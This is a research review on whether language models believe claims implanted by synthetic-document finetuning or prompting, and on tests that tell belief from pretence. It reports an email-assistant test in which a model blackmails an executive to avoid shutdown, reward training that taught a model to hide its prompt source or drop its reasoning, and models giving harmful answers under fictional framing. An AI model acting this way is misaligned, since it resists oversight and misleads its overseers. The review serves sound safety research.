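Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, study the network itself. They note that economists can find out what people believe by offering bets, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers can, however, read and alter everything inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and that the network uses to work out its output. They argue that a system trained only to predict text could still track truth, because doing so may be a means of predicting text well. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction,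 and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it comes out right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins the two.
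- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the network draws on it to produce its answers. In one of their imagined cases, a model recommends an umbrella for staying dry. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the representation.

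None of the first three is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts, and accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence is also too weak a test, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy it. Personas make that problem worse. If Aristotle was reasonably consistent, "true according to Aristotle" will also pass most tests of logic, so a coherent probe may only be detecting the opinions of whoever is speaking.

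Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that networks have a representation that meets all four requirements. If no representation does, they think it would not be very helpful to say that networks have beliefs.

### The assistant, or one of its characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah prefer to attribute beliefs to the assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) similarly argues that so far as a model has a "self", it is the assistant. Its evidence concerns whether models can recognise their own writing, which some post-trained models can do and base models can't. In one test, the researchers measured how surprising each token of text the model had written as another persona was to the network under the assistant's prompt. Surprise started well above the comparison level and declined only as the text gave more evidence that someone else was speaking. So the network predicts the assistant's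 writing by default. That makes the assistant the obvious persona to ask about, but it doesn't show that the facts the assistant relies on are stored for the assistant alone.

If the assistant is the believer, it believes the cake claim when it consistently asserts 450°F and reasons from that figure across conversations. The contents of the grandmother's recipe card don't matter.

Keeling and Street choose a smaller unit, the character that takes shape in one conversation as the user and the model each build up a picture of the other. They begin with a case in which characters don't have minds. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen by attributing beliefs and desires to her, but he can do just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants an enjoyable game and has beliefs about how the queen behaves.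 Assuming that only the two players have minds explains as much as assuming that the two characters have them too, and it still explains what happens when a player drops out of character. The queen's beliefs are therefore only part of Roberta's.

A chatbot's character is different only if there is no Roberta behind it. Keeling and Street give two reasons for thinking there isn't. First, several copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one conversation. Second, Marks and colleagues observed that post-trained networks behave much like base models outside the chat format, which suggests that the networks have no unified psychology of their own.

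The second reason is weaker for facts than for aims. A network that treats a request for a poem as part of a data file may have no aim of helping anyone, yet still use the same geography there as in a chat. For facts, the economy that counted against the queen can also count against separate believers. Describing what 50 characters believe about 1,000 matters takes 50,000 entries if each character is treated separately, but only 2,000 if they share one stock of 1,000 facts, with 20 exceptions each. Keeling and Street could reply that a stock of facts is not a mind, which seems fair. But the stock of facts may be all we need to tell whether a network has absorbed a claim about ovens.

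### The conversation as a thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether language models have real beliefs by introducing *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if one can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". For example, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

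Chalmers considers several candidates for what holds the quasi-beliefs in a chat. He rules out the weights because they are only numbers until a computer runs them. He rules out a particular piece of hardware because it handles many people's chats at once, and a single chat can move between machines. He also rules out a running copy of one model, because another model can replace it halfway through the chat. He settles on the *thread*, a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. This text works roughly as a memory.

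A thread can include several characters. A user might ask the assistant to speak as Aristotle for ten turns and then stop. The thread continues throughout, so we can ask whether it believed for those ten turns that the Earth stands still. Here it matters whether the model merely plays the role or has realised it, a distinction from Chalmers that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises.

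We can spell this out using quasi-beliefs. A thread plays Aristotle if the best interpretation of everything it does includes the belief that the Earth moves, together with an intention to talk like Aristotle. It realises Aristotle if the best interpretation includes no such background belief. If the user asks the assistant to come back and it then says that the Earth moves, that doesn't show whether the thread was playing or realising Aristotle, because it may have believed this all along or may have just changed.

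The blog post objects that a single prompt can invert quasi-beliefs. When the model is told to act as a villain, its apparent convictions reverse, which looks more like a prediction that depends heavily on context than a state of mind. But the prompt mostly reverses what the speaker wants and approves of. A villain who plans to poison a reservoir relies on the same facts about chemistry as the assistant who refuses to help him. Chalmers replies to worries about instability that a consistent core is enough for interpretation to work, even if the model has no quasi-beliefs on some subjects.

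A claim that hasn't come up in a conversation is only in the weights, not in the transcript or the character as the user knows it. Changing the model mid-conversation would show this. Suppose a model trained on the cake claim is helping someone plan a birthday party, and the original model, without this training, takes over before anyone mentions ovens. The thread and the character continue, but the next question about cakes will probably get the answer 350°F. If the trained model had already recommended 450°F, the original model might keep to that for consistency.

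### Nothing at all

The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the lasting partner in a chat is an illusion. Keeling and Street quote his argument that every step of a conversation is a separate processing event, so one step may happen in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Only the written record connects the steps. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states within a single step, but he denies that these form a lasting companion.

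Keeling and Street argue that the character exists in the conversation, so it doesn't matter which machine produces the next line. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to the next. They also reject the idea that users invent the character, because two people who disagree about what a chatbot character thinks can check by asking it. They contrast this with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the man's brother joined him on the island and each had to predict Wilson's behaviour, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could correct them.

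Birch's argument is weak against implanted claims, because ten copies of a network in ten data centres have the same weights. If the training worked, all ten will give 450°F.

*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a more sweeping case against attributing beliefs to language models, on the grounds that nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics. But one could equally say that nothing happens inside a skull except electrochemistry. A complete account of the cells in the Game of Life doesn't rule out gliders, which are patterns those cells form.

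Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and that users treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. People can still learn from them, much as they learn from scientific instruments. On this view, training a model on hot ovens would be more like setting a thermometer wrong than like deceiving someone.

Shanahan's reservations about the word "belief" depend on what the system can do. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* points out that a simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water, as a robot with a camera might. So the word might fit the same weights better in one system than in another.

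### What should happen when the speaker changes

| Candidate | Who defends it | It believes the cake claim if | When the role changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Herrmann and Levinstein, if their requirements are met | It represents 450°F as true and uses this to produce text | The representation stays. Each speaker says what that speaker would know |
| The assistant | Marks and colleagues; *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* | The assistant asserts and reasons from 450°F across conversations | Other speakers may go back to 350°F |
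| A character in one conversation | Keeling and Street | The best account of that conversation needs the character to believe it | A new character may have new beliefs |
| The conversation | Chalmers, for quasi-belief | The thread as a whole behaves as if it were so | The quasi-belief stays if the new role is only played, and may change if it is realised |
| Nothing | Birch, for a lasting partner; Mallory | Nothing would count | No particular pattern follows |

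These predictions are partly this reference's own extension, since most of the works don't discuss implanted claims. Several can also be true at once, since a network could represent the 450°F claim as true while each character who relies on it believes it too. For a claim that researchers have trained into the weights, the clearest contrast is between the first two rows, because only belief by the network requires the claim to appear in the right places outside the assistant's lines.

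### Must every persona use the same code?

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity across subjects because researchers would like to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, and they couldn't do that with a method that works only for statements about cities. They call the requirement pragmatic and expect its form to change as methods improve. They also mention some evidence against a strict version. In one experiment, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated.

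The requirement should hold across personas if we are looking for the network's belief, but only within one persona if we are looking for that persona's belief.

The first candidate is the network itself. Its code (how the activations mark a statement as true) and its content (which statements they mark) could each stay the same when the speaker changes. If the code stays the same, but a probe classifies "the Earth orbits the Sun" as true while the assistant is speaking and as false while Aristotle is, then either the network's belief has changed or the probe is detecting the speaker's opinion. Either way, the probe hasn't found something that the network believes regardless of who is speaking. If the code changes, researchers can't interpret the probe's result for Aristotle until they learn the new code.

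Aristotle's own beliefs have to pass a weaker test. If we couldn't read his views on planets in the same way as his views on animals, we would have little reason to treat them as one character's beliefs. But his views don't have to use the same code as Darwin's, just as two people can hold the same opinion without using the same brain cells.

A probe's failure across personas wouldn't be conclusive. A network might represent truth along one direction and reverse it when writing a liar's lines. Herrmann and Levinstein count such a reversal between topics as a change of code, but a researcher who knew the rule could correct for it and again have one method that works everywhere. A network might also track both what is true and what the speaker thinks is true. A probe would then have to pick out what is true, which is difficult if its training examples all come from speakers who are right.

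### Why a good Aristotle has to be wrong

A network's writing should change with the role it plays, even if its view of the Earth and the Sun stays the same. When it plays Aristotle competently, for example, it denies that the Earth moves. If we counted a claim as the network's belief only when every character it plays asserts it, we would have to conclude that no network knows the Earth orbits the Sun.

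The standard would also reward the wrong result. A network would pass if it made every character insist on 450°F, even a pastry chef whom the story describes as the fiercest opponent of that temperature. But it would be treating this claim differently from everything it learned in pre-training, since it can write characters who deny ordinary facts. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about how a model uses its beliefs. Having more true beliefs helps a model whose goal is to tell the truth, and it also helps one whose goal is to deceive, although the two will say opposite things. One can't infer the belief from a sentence without considering who is speaking.

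A better test is whether an implanted claim appears and disappears for the same speakers as a fact that the network really knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues already define belief depth by comparison with genuine knowledge, and the comparison can include changes of speaker. The known fact has to be one that the same speakers would know and could plausibly deny. For the claim about cakes, it might be that meringues need a low oven, at around 200°F (93°C). The fact that the Earth orbits the Sun would be a poor match, since bakers in stories seldom have reason to mention it.

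Sturgeon and colleagues use a related kind of matching. For each historical character, they pair false statements that the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two kinds can't come from their falsity and more likely comes from what the character would have thought.

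### Measuring the match

The comparison can be put into a number. Let b(c, r) be the share of answers in role r that assert claim c or reason from it. If k is the known fact, c the implanted claim and n the number of roles, then

D = (1/n) Σᵣ |b(c, r) − b(k, r)|,

where the sum runs over the roles. D is 0 if the two have the same share in every role, and it can't exceed 1. The following numbers are invented.

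| Role | Known fact | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| User turn | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Present-day baker in a story | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Character who denies the claim | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **D** | | **0.02** | **0.38** |

The gaps for claim A are 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, with a mean of about 0.02. The gaps for claim B are 0.03, 0.75, 0.73 and 0, with a mean of about 0.38. Both claims score 0.95 in the assistant role, so testing the assistant alone can't distinguish them. Testing the character who denies the claim can't either, because that character would deny it wherever it was stored. Only the results for the user and the baker show that claim B has hardly spread beyond the assistant.

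If a network without the training gave the false answer once in a hundred times in every role, its D would be about 0.71. A claim with a share of 0.95 in all four roles would have a D of 0.25, nearly all of it from the character who ought to deny the claim.

Small differences in D mean little without enough answers. With 100 answers per role for the claim and 100 for the known fact, two claims with the same underlying shares would still give a D of roughly 0.03 by chance, so Claim A's 0.02 can't be distinguished from a perfect match. Researchers would also want to compare the claim with several known facts, because known facts differ from one another. If two ordinary facts about baking typically have a D of 0.10 between them, a D of 0.12 for an implanted claim would not be unusual.

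D also depends on which roles are included. Adding three more versions of the assistant, each with a gap of 0.03, would lower claim B's D from 0.38 to 0.23, even though the claim would be just as absent from the user's and the baker's lines. Each role's share should therefore appear next to the average.

A low D is also compatible with more than one holder. Keeling and Street could say that every speaker who relies on claim A believes it. Birch could say that none does, and that the same goes for meringues. Claim B's profile narrows the choice more, because it fits the assistant much better than it fits a stock of facts that every speaker draws on.

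D also cannot show why two profiles match. The researchers may have changed one stored fact that the assistant, the user and the baker all rely on. But if the training material included stories about bakers and chats with the loss computed on both speakers' words, the network could have learned the claim separately for each role. It might also have treated the questions as being about an invented world with hot ovens, in which case it could answer consistently in every role without having changed how it represents real ovens.

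## Can a test tell believing from pretending to believe?

A network that answers questions about ovens as if they concerned an invented world is, in effect, pretending. It gives the same answers a believer would, but it keeps 350°F as its figure for real kitchens and could go back to it. A good test of belief should detect this pretense. The easiest way to check whether a test does is to run it on a model that has just been told to pretend, since we then know that the model is pretending.

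### A prompt that passes every question

The sceptic who called metrics the field's main problem ran this check on four measures from Wang and colleagues. All four consist of questions put to the model:

- *MCQ Knowledge*: a multiple-choice question whose options include the implanted claim but not the truth.
- *MCQ Distinguish*: a multiple-choice question that offers both.
- *Open Belief*: an open question on the subject, to see whether the answer fits the claim.
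- *Generative Distinguish*: the model sees both versions and has to think through which one it believes.

Wang and colleagues had already compared SDF with the much cruder method of stating the false claim in the system prompt. The sceptic thinks we learn more from this comparison about the measures than about SDF. One sentence in a system prompt doesn't change what a model believes in any sense that matters here, so a high score, which this method often gets on MCQ Knowledge, is a false positive.

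For a replication, the sceptic used the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. The sugar actually helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 10,000 documents that mention the claim. The sceptic trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on them for three passes, then asked it roughly 50 questions per measure. Without training, the model scored close to 0% on almost every measure. With the claim in its system prompt, it did well only on MCQ Knowledge.

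The sceptic then put ten sample exchanges into the prompt, each showing an assistant going along with a false statement. When the statements were popular misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, scores on open questions rose but the MCQ Distinguish score hardly changed. When they were blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the honey-trained model on all four measures. The blatant examples seemed to work as a hint to pretend. So the sceptic dropped the examples and told the model, "Pretend that the following false fact is true", along with the claim and an instruction to answer every question accordingly.

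That prompt scored 100% on all four measures. It still scored at or very near 100% when the sceptic added a warning that the model had just been finetuned on something false, or also stated the true fact in the system prompt.

Bayes' rule shows how little a perfect score is then worth. Let B stand for believing and P for pretending. After a model passes a test,

odds(B : P) after = odds(B : P) before × Pr(pass | B) / Pr(pass | P).

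If pretenders always pass, believers can't pass more often than they do, so a pass can't make belief any more likely relative to pretence than it was before. A useful test is one that pretenders rarely pass. If believers passed 90% of the time and pretenders 20%, one pass would turn even odds into 4.5 to 1 in favour of belief, and one failure would turn them into 8 to 1 against.

### Does it matter if nobody asked for a pretence?

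One objection, which the sceptic considers fair, is that a test can be good even if someone can rig the result. A pregnancy test is a good test even though adding hormones to the sample can produce a false positive. Models usually answer straight questions with what they take to be true, and a model whose prompt orders it to pretend hasn't been asked a straight question. Someone who uses the four measures as intended, with no such order in the prompt, could therefore trust the results.

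The sceptic accepts this for ordinary models, but not for models in which researchers have tried to implant a claim. These researchers try many techniques and keep the ones that score best. If some technique works by implicitly instructing the model to play along, it will score very well, and the researchers will keep it. A statement can work as an instruction without being worded as one. Prompts often begin by telling a model that it is an expert chess player, for example, and models respond by acting the part. A model that reads an implausible statement about its situation, such as that its developer is about to train it to hate animals, may likewise take it as an instruction to act as if the statement were true.

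Such statements are a main reason researchers want to implant claims at all. Researchers want to know what a model would do if it believed it had a chance to escape its developer's control, and they can find out safely only by making it believe this when it is false. If the model then tries to escape, they will want to conclude that it would do the same if the chance were real, and a critic will answer that it was acting out a story.

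### Raising the price of pretending

An actor will drink from a glass they are pretending is poisoned, but not from one they believe is poisoned. The sceptic tried to build a test on the same idea. Developers train assistants to avoid harming people, so a model that is only pretending to believe something might stop pretending when its answer would hurt someone.

For this the sceptic used the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink because sodium hypochlorite replaces the electrolytes lost in sweat. (Bleach causes chemical burns, and sweat contains no hypochlorite.) Claude did not help with the documents, so the sceptic generated them with help from a Qwen model. The training was otherwise the same as for honey. In the test questions, a user who clearly intends to drink undiluted bleach asks whether they should. The danger had to be unmistakable because Llama kept up the pretence if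 the user mentioned diluting the bleach.

On the four ordinary measures, the model ordered to pretend scored 100% again. On the harm questions it scored about 20%, so the new test detected most of the pretending. But no method scored high on these questions, and the model trained on the bleach documents scored lower than the one ordered to pretend.

One possible explanation is that nothing could pass such a test. The sceptic rejects this because Llama recommends Gatorade, which it believes is a sports drink, and would presumably recommend bleach if it believed that bleach was one too. Another possible explanation is that SDF doesn't produce real belief. The sceptic thinks it more likely that the model got too little training for such an absurd claim.

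A commenter on the results thought the bleach-trained model had probably never learned the claim, because it had also done badly on Open Belief and Generative Distinguish. The commenter guessed that Qwen had written poor documents, some of which never stated the claim clearly, while others stated it and then called it false. If so, the experiment shows that a model told to pretend mostly stops pretending when someone could get hurt, but we learn almost nothing about SDF from it. The commenter suggested teaching a claim that is harmless until someone combines it with something else. For example, a model that has learned that uranium is lighter than air could be asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

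The test also assumes that a model keeps its aversion to harm while playing a part. The sceptic later found a counterexample in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Given a long prompt about a fictional training programme for Anthropic's Claude, R1 gave harmful answers even when the prompt labelled the setting as fiction. Its written reasoning acknowledged the label. A model like that can pass a harm test without holding the belief being tested.

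Slocum and colleagues ran a larger version of the test. They wrote scenarios in which acting on an implanted claim would do real harm, and compared SDF models with a model without SDF training that was told to pretend to believe the claim. The pretending model often went along with the claims on ordinary questions. In the harmful scenarios it did so far less often than the SDF models, at least for subtle technical claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff. This supports the commenter's reading. When the documents are sound and the claim isn't as wild as drinking bleach, an SDF model will act on the claim in harmful scenarios where a pretending model mostly won't.

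### Three ways to implant a claim, under pressure

Slocum and colleagues added the harm scenarios to a broader comparison of three methods for implanting their 24 false claims. The first two were SDF and prompting. To give prompting its best chance, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the most effective one.

The third method, mechanistic editing, changes the weights directly. AlphaEdit, the technique used, treats part of the network as a store that maps a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, to an object, such as 350°F. It computes a change to the weights that maps the same subject to 450°F instead. AlphaEdit suits single sentences, so the researchers had to break each universe context into short statements and edit them one by one. A statement like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too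 short for the network to connect with the right amendment, but a longer version mixes the rest of the sentence into the representation that AlphaEdit edits.

Besides the Fermi estimates, the researchers gave the models practical jobs, such as writing the code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences of a claim without mentioning the claim itself, for instance what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Edited models mostly failed to use the claims. Prompted and SDF models used them at a high rate in the practical jobs, except for the egregious claims, and also used them when answering the indirect questions.

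One of the claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked each model whether a master's programme in finance should require courses in psychology. The SDF model and the prompted model both answered yes and cited the same invented Stanford brain-scanning study. The edited model gave balanced advice and mentioned neither the sequence nor the study. The first two answers gave no way to tell which model had the claim in its weights and which had it in its prompt.

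The two models responded differently under pressure. Another false claim was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. When the system prompt told the models to answer by what they "actually believe", the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed, with the invented margin. The prompted model said that voters had defeated it and gave the amendment's real name instead of the invented one. In a four-turn debate on the same claim, the SDF model defended the result with details about rural turnout. The prompted model apologised, hedged, and ended by calling its own account "problematic", though it never quite said that the amendment had failed.

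These transcripts are typical. Across most types of claim, telling the models to say what they believe lowered the rate only slightly for SDF models but a great deal for prompted models. When asked to criticise a text containing their claim, SDF models usually found nothing wrong with it, and they often tried to persuade the model arguing against them.

More time to think also made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The model changed its position in at most 10% of these chains of reasoning. In one chain, it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still decided on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that present training methods give models no reason to question what they already hold, which would make long reflection a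 weaker test than it sounds.

The egregious claims fared worse. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, yet correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model that believed the law wouldn't do that, but one that was only pretending, with a stable picture of the real world, would have no particular reason to drop the pretence on one task and not the other. It seems more likely that the training left two competing answers in the weights, and that the form of the question determines which one the model gives.

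### When an order to be honest meets an order to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tested the sceptic's prompt by telling a model to pretend that a whole universe context was true. The model again did well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions offering both answers, but its scores fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Such instructions barely affected SDF models, so the researchers conclude that these models are not simply pretending.

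This is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's finding that a pretending model kept its near-perfect scores after a warning about false finetuning. But the sceptic used one sentence about honey, while Slocum and colleagues used several paragraphs on each of many claims, and the added instructions may not have been equally forceful. Both prompts contained two conflicting instructions. A model may keep up the pretence because it is obeying the first or drop it because it is obeying the second, so the outcome partly measures which instruction the model prioritises.

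Another kind of pressure turned out not to measure belief. Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search in which the model finds a page containing the true account, and SDF models then gave up much of their implanted claim. In the control, an ordinary model without SDF training found a page with the false account, and for most types of claim it gave up the truth about as readily. If the first result proved that SDF models had only been pretending, the control would prove the same about ordinary models and nearly everything they know.

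### Probes that pretence can fool

Standard truth probes examine the inside of the network rather than its behaviour, which depends heavily on instructions, but they did no better than the questionnaires at telling prompted claims from SDF claims. With both prompting and SDF, the probes classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false for most types of claim.

The prompted claims are the ones that collapsed under pressure, so the probes were wrong about them if they were meant to detect lasting belief. But the probes may have correctly detected whether a statement fits the preceding text, or whether the current speaker accepts it. A prompted network has just read several paragraphs describing a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, and 450°F is correct relative to that text. Either kind of probe would therefore give the result we see, and neither could distinguish a believer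 from a committed pretender.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. Unlike a standard probe, an adversarial probe is trained on examples that include implanted falsehoods labelled false, so it could find any direction in the activations that separates them from true claims. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because the probe has to classify the 20 implanted truths as true, it can't succeed just by detecting which subjects came from synthetic documents.

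This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, whichever method implanted them. The exceptions were SDF claims about recent events, including all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For these exceptions, the researchers found no single direction that separates the implanted claim from real knowledge.

If a probe trained to catch false claims misses one, that is fairly good evidence that the network stores that claim the same way it stores other facts. Catching the claim is weaker evidence that the network disbelieves it, because the probe may have relied partly on the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

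### A model trained to believe its prompt

So far, prompting has been the example of shallow belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make prompted beliefs as deep as those produced by SDF. SDF needs a new training run for every claim, so they wanted a single model that would believe anything written between two markers labelled "facts" in its prompt.

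Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, starts from a bank of 10,280 false facts across 31 subjects. For each fact they use, language models write up to 500 documents that take it for granted. Each training example has the fact between the markers, followed by one of its documents, and the loss is computed only on the document. The network can therefore predict the documents better if it treats the text between the markers as true. The researchers mix in documents about true facts, so that the markers don't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with no fact or an irrelevant one, so that the model doesn't bring up the fact where it isn't relevant. They then test the model on false facts it wasn't trained on.

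They also use a stricter score than the sceptic's four. The *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the markers or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. An untrained model that goes along with a false fact in its prompt nearly always cites the prompt as its source. In one response that counts towards the belief rate, the trained model is given a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. It works out the company's age and writes in its reasoning, "I remember that it was founded in 1995".

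On simple questions about facts the model had not seen, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts. It then rose by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. This test was easier because its facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On two public collections of false statements, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

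On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single fact, except on events after the knowledge cutoff. It did less well when the user asked whether the fact was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked and demanded a correction. The original model held to the false fact in about two of 320 conversations (0.6%), which covered 80 facts. The prompt-conditioned model held to it 47% of the time, and ordinary SDF models did so more often.

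The strict score matters because a judge who looked only at the answers would have called a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, a success. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90% of them, but the share of responses that did so without citing the prompt never rose above 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of this apparent belief came from following the markers.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried the use that had worried the sceptic. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a test in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive who is about to shut it down, and told the model that the mailbox was a real corporate account. It blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this statement between the markers, 13 with it elsewhere in the system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message, and 13 without it. The model rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so the statement could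 change little. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed it, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a statement or only acts as if it were true.

### Looking for the word "false"

To get beyond behaviour, they used a tool called the Jacobian lens. Ordinarily, a network turns its activations into words only after the last layer. The lens estimates which words the activations at an earlier layer are pushing towards. If **h** is the list of activations at layer l, the lens computes

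scores = U · norm(J_l **h**).

J_l is a table of numbers that approximates how a small change at layer l would alter the network's final activations. The network's own last steps then rescale the result (norm) and convert it into a score for every token (U). Sutradhar and Roger count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The idea is that such words will tend to score highly when a model repeats something it takes to be untrue, even if it never writes them.

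They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the network's 36, at the point where it has just finished reading the fact.

| Model | Fact between the markers | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another SDF model's training | 0.324 |
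| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

An ordinary SDF model therefore still reacts to other people's falsehoods but not to the one it was trained on, as we would expect if it had come to believe that one falsehood and otherwise kept its judgement. The prompt-conditioned model doesn't react to anything between the markers.

Sutradhar and Roger got the same pattern when they fitted a new lens to each trained model, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because a lens fitted to the original model no longer worked after training. They also placed a standard set of false statements in the system prompt, with and without the markers. The original model's count was 1.46 with the markers and 1.74 without them. The trained models' counts were at most 0.01 with the markers and about 0.3 without them.

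Those last figures have two possible explanations. The markers may make the network treat a statement as true, or they may switch off its reaction to falsehood, much as a reader stops objecting after the words "once upon a time". The drop from 1.74 to about 0.3 outside the markers suggests that training had dulled the reaction generally. The comparison also lacks the most obvious control, a model told to pretend. If that model's count were also near zero, the lens would have the same weakness as the standard probes.

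The lens is also better at comparing models than at comparing facts. In the prompt-conditioned model, the count of falsity words for a fact had almost no relation to how often the model stuck to that fact under push-back (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean the model always stuck less often to facts with higher counts).

### Training against the test

After prompt-conditioned SDF, the model sometimes revealed its source with phrases like "the provided facts state". Sutradhar and Roger tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge gave an answer a point only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the markers or the system prompt, in its reasoning or anywhere else.

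The belief rate went up, and on some tests the model matched ordinary SDF. But the training rewarded nearly the same thing that the belief rate measures, so the higher rate is weak evidence of belief. Before this training, silence about the prompt was informative, because a model that was only going along with the prompt usually said so. Suppose believers stayed silent 90% of the time and pretenders 10%. Silence would then multiply the odds of belief by 9. If training teaches pretenders to stay silent 85% of the time, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

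Some of their failed attempts show how readily a model finds such shortcuts. An early version of the reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers acting on the fact reached 95%, but between 78% and 93% of those cited the prompt. In another run, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, where it might have revealed the source, and its belief rate was 100%.

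Measures that weren't part of the reward are more trustworthy. When challenged, the model held to the fact 55% of the time, up from 47%, though chance could account for much of that rise. It did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the true fact. The lens count stayed low, and within this model facts with higher counts were now held less often (a correlation of −0.37). These results fit a model that mainly learned not to mention its source and perhaps became a little firmer. Sutradhar and Roger themselves warn that the training might have changed what the model mentions without changing how much it believes.

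### Which pretence does a test catch?

The probability that a pretender passes a test, Pr(pass | P), depends on who is pretending and why. The easiest pretender to catch is a model that has been prompted to play along and has no reason to continue once asked to stop. Multiple-choice questions, Fermi estimates and standard probes don't catch it. An explicit request for its real opinion, a determined opponent or a user about to get hurt usually will, although the honey experiment shows that a mild warning may not. SDF models pass these tests on most claims that don't contradict basic knowledge, so for such claims we can be fairly confident that SDF does more than give the model a hidden instruction to play along.

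Pretence is harder to detect in a model that learned it during training than in one whose prompt tells it to pretend. There is no order in the prompt for a later instruction to cancel, and the model may treat "say what you actually believe" as part of the role-play. If training also rewarded the model for hiding the pretence, any behaviour the reward covered is useless as evidence of what it believes. Researchers would have to rely on tests that played no part in the training. Adversarial probes and the Jacobian lens qualify for now, but they would stop qualifying as soon as someone used them to choose between training methods, even without including them in a reward.

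No test described here would catch a network that uses 350°F when it writes as any speaker except a sincere assistant who believes the answer is 450°F. The assistant gives 450°F when asked for its true opinion, argues for it, and recommends it when a mistake would be serious. The word "false" doesn't appear in the background, because nothing is false from the assistant's point of view. The network is pretending only as an author does when writing a character who is wrong. To detect that, researchers have to read the activations while the network writes as a speaker whose errors they already know, such as Aristotle, who held that the Earth stands still.

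## Does playing a character change what the network represents as true?

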